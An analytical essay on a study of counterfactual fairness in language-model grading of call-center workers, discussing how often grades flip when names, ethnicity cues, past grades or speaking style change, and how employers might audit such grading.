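Companies increasingly use language models to grade call-center workers. Human reviewers typically check fewer than 5% of calls, while a model can grade all of them. The grades can affect pay and promotion, so a wrong grade can cause a harm of allocation. The models also write coaching notes, which can cause a harm of representation if they repeat stereotypes about a worker's group.

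*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* comes from staff of Observe.AI, a company in this business. They had 18 models grade 3,000 real transcripts by answering yes-or-no questions such as "Did the agent greet the customer?", where "agent" means the worker. They then changed one of 13 features and had the models grade the transcripts again. Some changes altered the worker's identity, such as gender, ethnicity, religion or disability. Others added background information, such as earlier grades, or altered the worker's style, such as by making an apology more formal. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, checked that each new version kept the original meaning.

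On average, 5.4% to 13.0% of answers flipped, depending on the model. Changing the gender flipped 6.8% of answers across all the models. Changing the ethnicity flipped 6.0% when only the name changed and 9.7% when the researchers also added cues such as a few words of Spanish. Larger models generally did better, and telling models to be fair helped only a little.

The questions supply the kind of standard that Westen thought equality needs. If a worker said hello, the answer to the question about greeting is yes, whatever the worker's name. If the answer changes with the name, it must be wrong for one version, and a worker wrongly given a "no" has a real complaint because the answer affects their grade. The cause of the change is less certain. One of the researchers' examples of a gender change replaces "Michael" with "Priya", which changes the apparent ethnicity too. The added Spanish words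 could also make a transcript harder for a model to follow, regardless of what they suggest about the worker.

A change of style can change the right answer. The researchers treat "I see" and "I am so incredibly sorry to hear that" as equivalent for grading. But one of their questions is whether the worker acknowledged the customer's concern, and a strict reviewer could reasonably answer no for "I see" and yes for the apology. Some such flips may therefore be correct, yet they raise the average flip rate as much as flips caused by a name.

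Models did worst when they saw a worker's earlier grades, for example a fall from 90 to 75. The flip rate then rose as high as 16.4%, although this information has nothing directly to do with social groups. Judging a call by earlier grades is unfair to anyone who has improved, whatever their gender or religion. It can also preserve an old inequality. If earlier reviewers marked a worker down for an accent, a model that uses past grades will pass the penalty on, even though it applies the same rule to everyone.

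Consistent errors are probably more common than flips. The models' average error rate was 17.8%. If that rate holds for both versions of each transcript, a gender flip rate of 6.8% implies that about 17.8 − 6.8/2 = 14.4% of answers were wrong under both names. All of these errors pass a name-swap test. Workers who lose marks through them still have a complaint about accuracy, though perhaps not about discrimination. If the errors fall mostly on people whose speech the models handle badly, the results are also unequal between groups.

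How much the flips matter depends on how the employer uses the grades. Suppose a company grades 50 of a worker's calls on ten questions each and pays a bonus based on the total. With a flip rate of 6.8%, about 34 of the 500 answers would change if the worker had a name of the other gender. If half of those changes would raise the grade and half would lower it, the total and the bonus stay the same. If all of them go against women, a woman's total falls by nearly seven percentage points. But if the company disciplines staff for a single bad call, flips can do serious harm even when they are balanced.

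To find out whether the grading is fair, an employer would therefore need more than name swaps. Experienced reviewers could take a sample of real calls by staff who speak different varieties of English and grade the transcripts with names removed. The employer could then compare the model's mistakes across these groups, as equalized odds requires, to see whether it more often marks down speakers of some varieties for answers that deserved a yes. The reviewers might share any bias the model has against a dialect, so at least some of them should speak those varieties.
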